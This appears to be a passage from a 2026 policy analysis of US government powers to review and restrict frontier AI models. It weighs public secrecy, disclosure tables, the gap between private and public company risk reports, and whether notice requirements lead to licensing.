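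The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. It wants every restriction to come with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the restriction. Anthropic also accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

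### Secrecy towards the public

The administration has also kept the rules for its reviews secret. Allen explains that in October it refused to give the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which had sued four federal bodies on September 1 to learn what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on. Conner adds that nobody outside knows whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation for access.

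Secret rules make abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but voters would have no way to find out if it did.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking test, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might get ideas from it. But this doesn't justify hiding the legal basis for the reviews or the names of the companies that take part. A law could treat different kinds of information differently:

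| Information | What officials would see | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and logs | Only what they need to check a report | Nothing |
| Size and dates of a run | The figures, in advance | Industry totals, after a delay |
| Questions in a hacking test | Everything | Nothing |
| Review rules and their legal basis | Everything | Everything |
| An order restricting a model | Everything | The order and the reasons, minus technical secrets |

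Companies may be more candid in private, so reporting only to officials could leave the public less well informed. For example, the private version of Anthropic's August risk report expressed less certainty than the public one that research had sped up by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate was just below two, Brinsa reports, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. The public learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions and was free to comment. A reporting law could give an independent reviewer the right to compare what a company tells the government with what it tells the public, and to say publicly whether the two match.

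### Does notice grow into control?

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that China turned a registration process into a licensing regime and that the United States could do the same. If a company can't earn revenue from a model until officials approve it, those officials can demand concessions. The institute expects the early demands to be reasonable but fears that later ones could restrict speech. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* favors letting standards develop from industry practice and argues that government vetting would slow innovation and shield established companies from competition.

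People who ask for notice often want more than notice. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report from Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists both access to models and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law. Amodei's principles and California's SB 27 also combine reporting with limits on development.

But requiring notice has not always led to control. President Biden's reporting requirement lasted about a year and was repealed without leading to licensing. The administration that repealed it later restricted two models without it. Regulators have lengthened Form PF since 2012, but fund managers still don't need permission for their trades. China's current rules apply before a public launch, so they show the risks of vetting finished products better than the risks of requiring notice of training runs.

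Clear rules could also reduce improvised intervention. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a White House that opposes regulation but intervenes company by company, creating major uncertainty. Some people in the industry now miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. Without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private orders to individual companies, according to Just Security's analysis of the Anthropic letter. With months of notice, officials could arrange tests and ask for better safeguards before a launch, instead of shutting off a model that people already relied on.

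However, a new law would not cancel existing powers. The June order ruled out compulsory licensing only under the order itself, and the Commerce Department used export law instead. Just Security had predicted in another article that courts would quickly block any permit scheme without a plausible legal basis, but the department claimed to have one. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the controls were gone within three weeks, and a court case can easily take longer.

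A reporting law would therefore restrain officials only if it also limited their powers under other laws. For example, Congress could forbid them to restrict a model solely because its developer had reported a large run. It could also require them to publish their reasons for any restriction, including one imposed through export controls, and make each restriction expire after 30 days unless a court extended it. Without such limits, a reporting law would probably lead to more intervention, because officials would learn about more projects and learn about them earlier. Some of that intervention might be justified, but the public would be no better able to judge it than in June.
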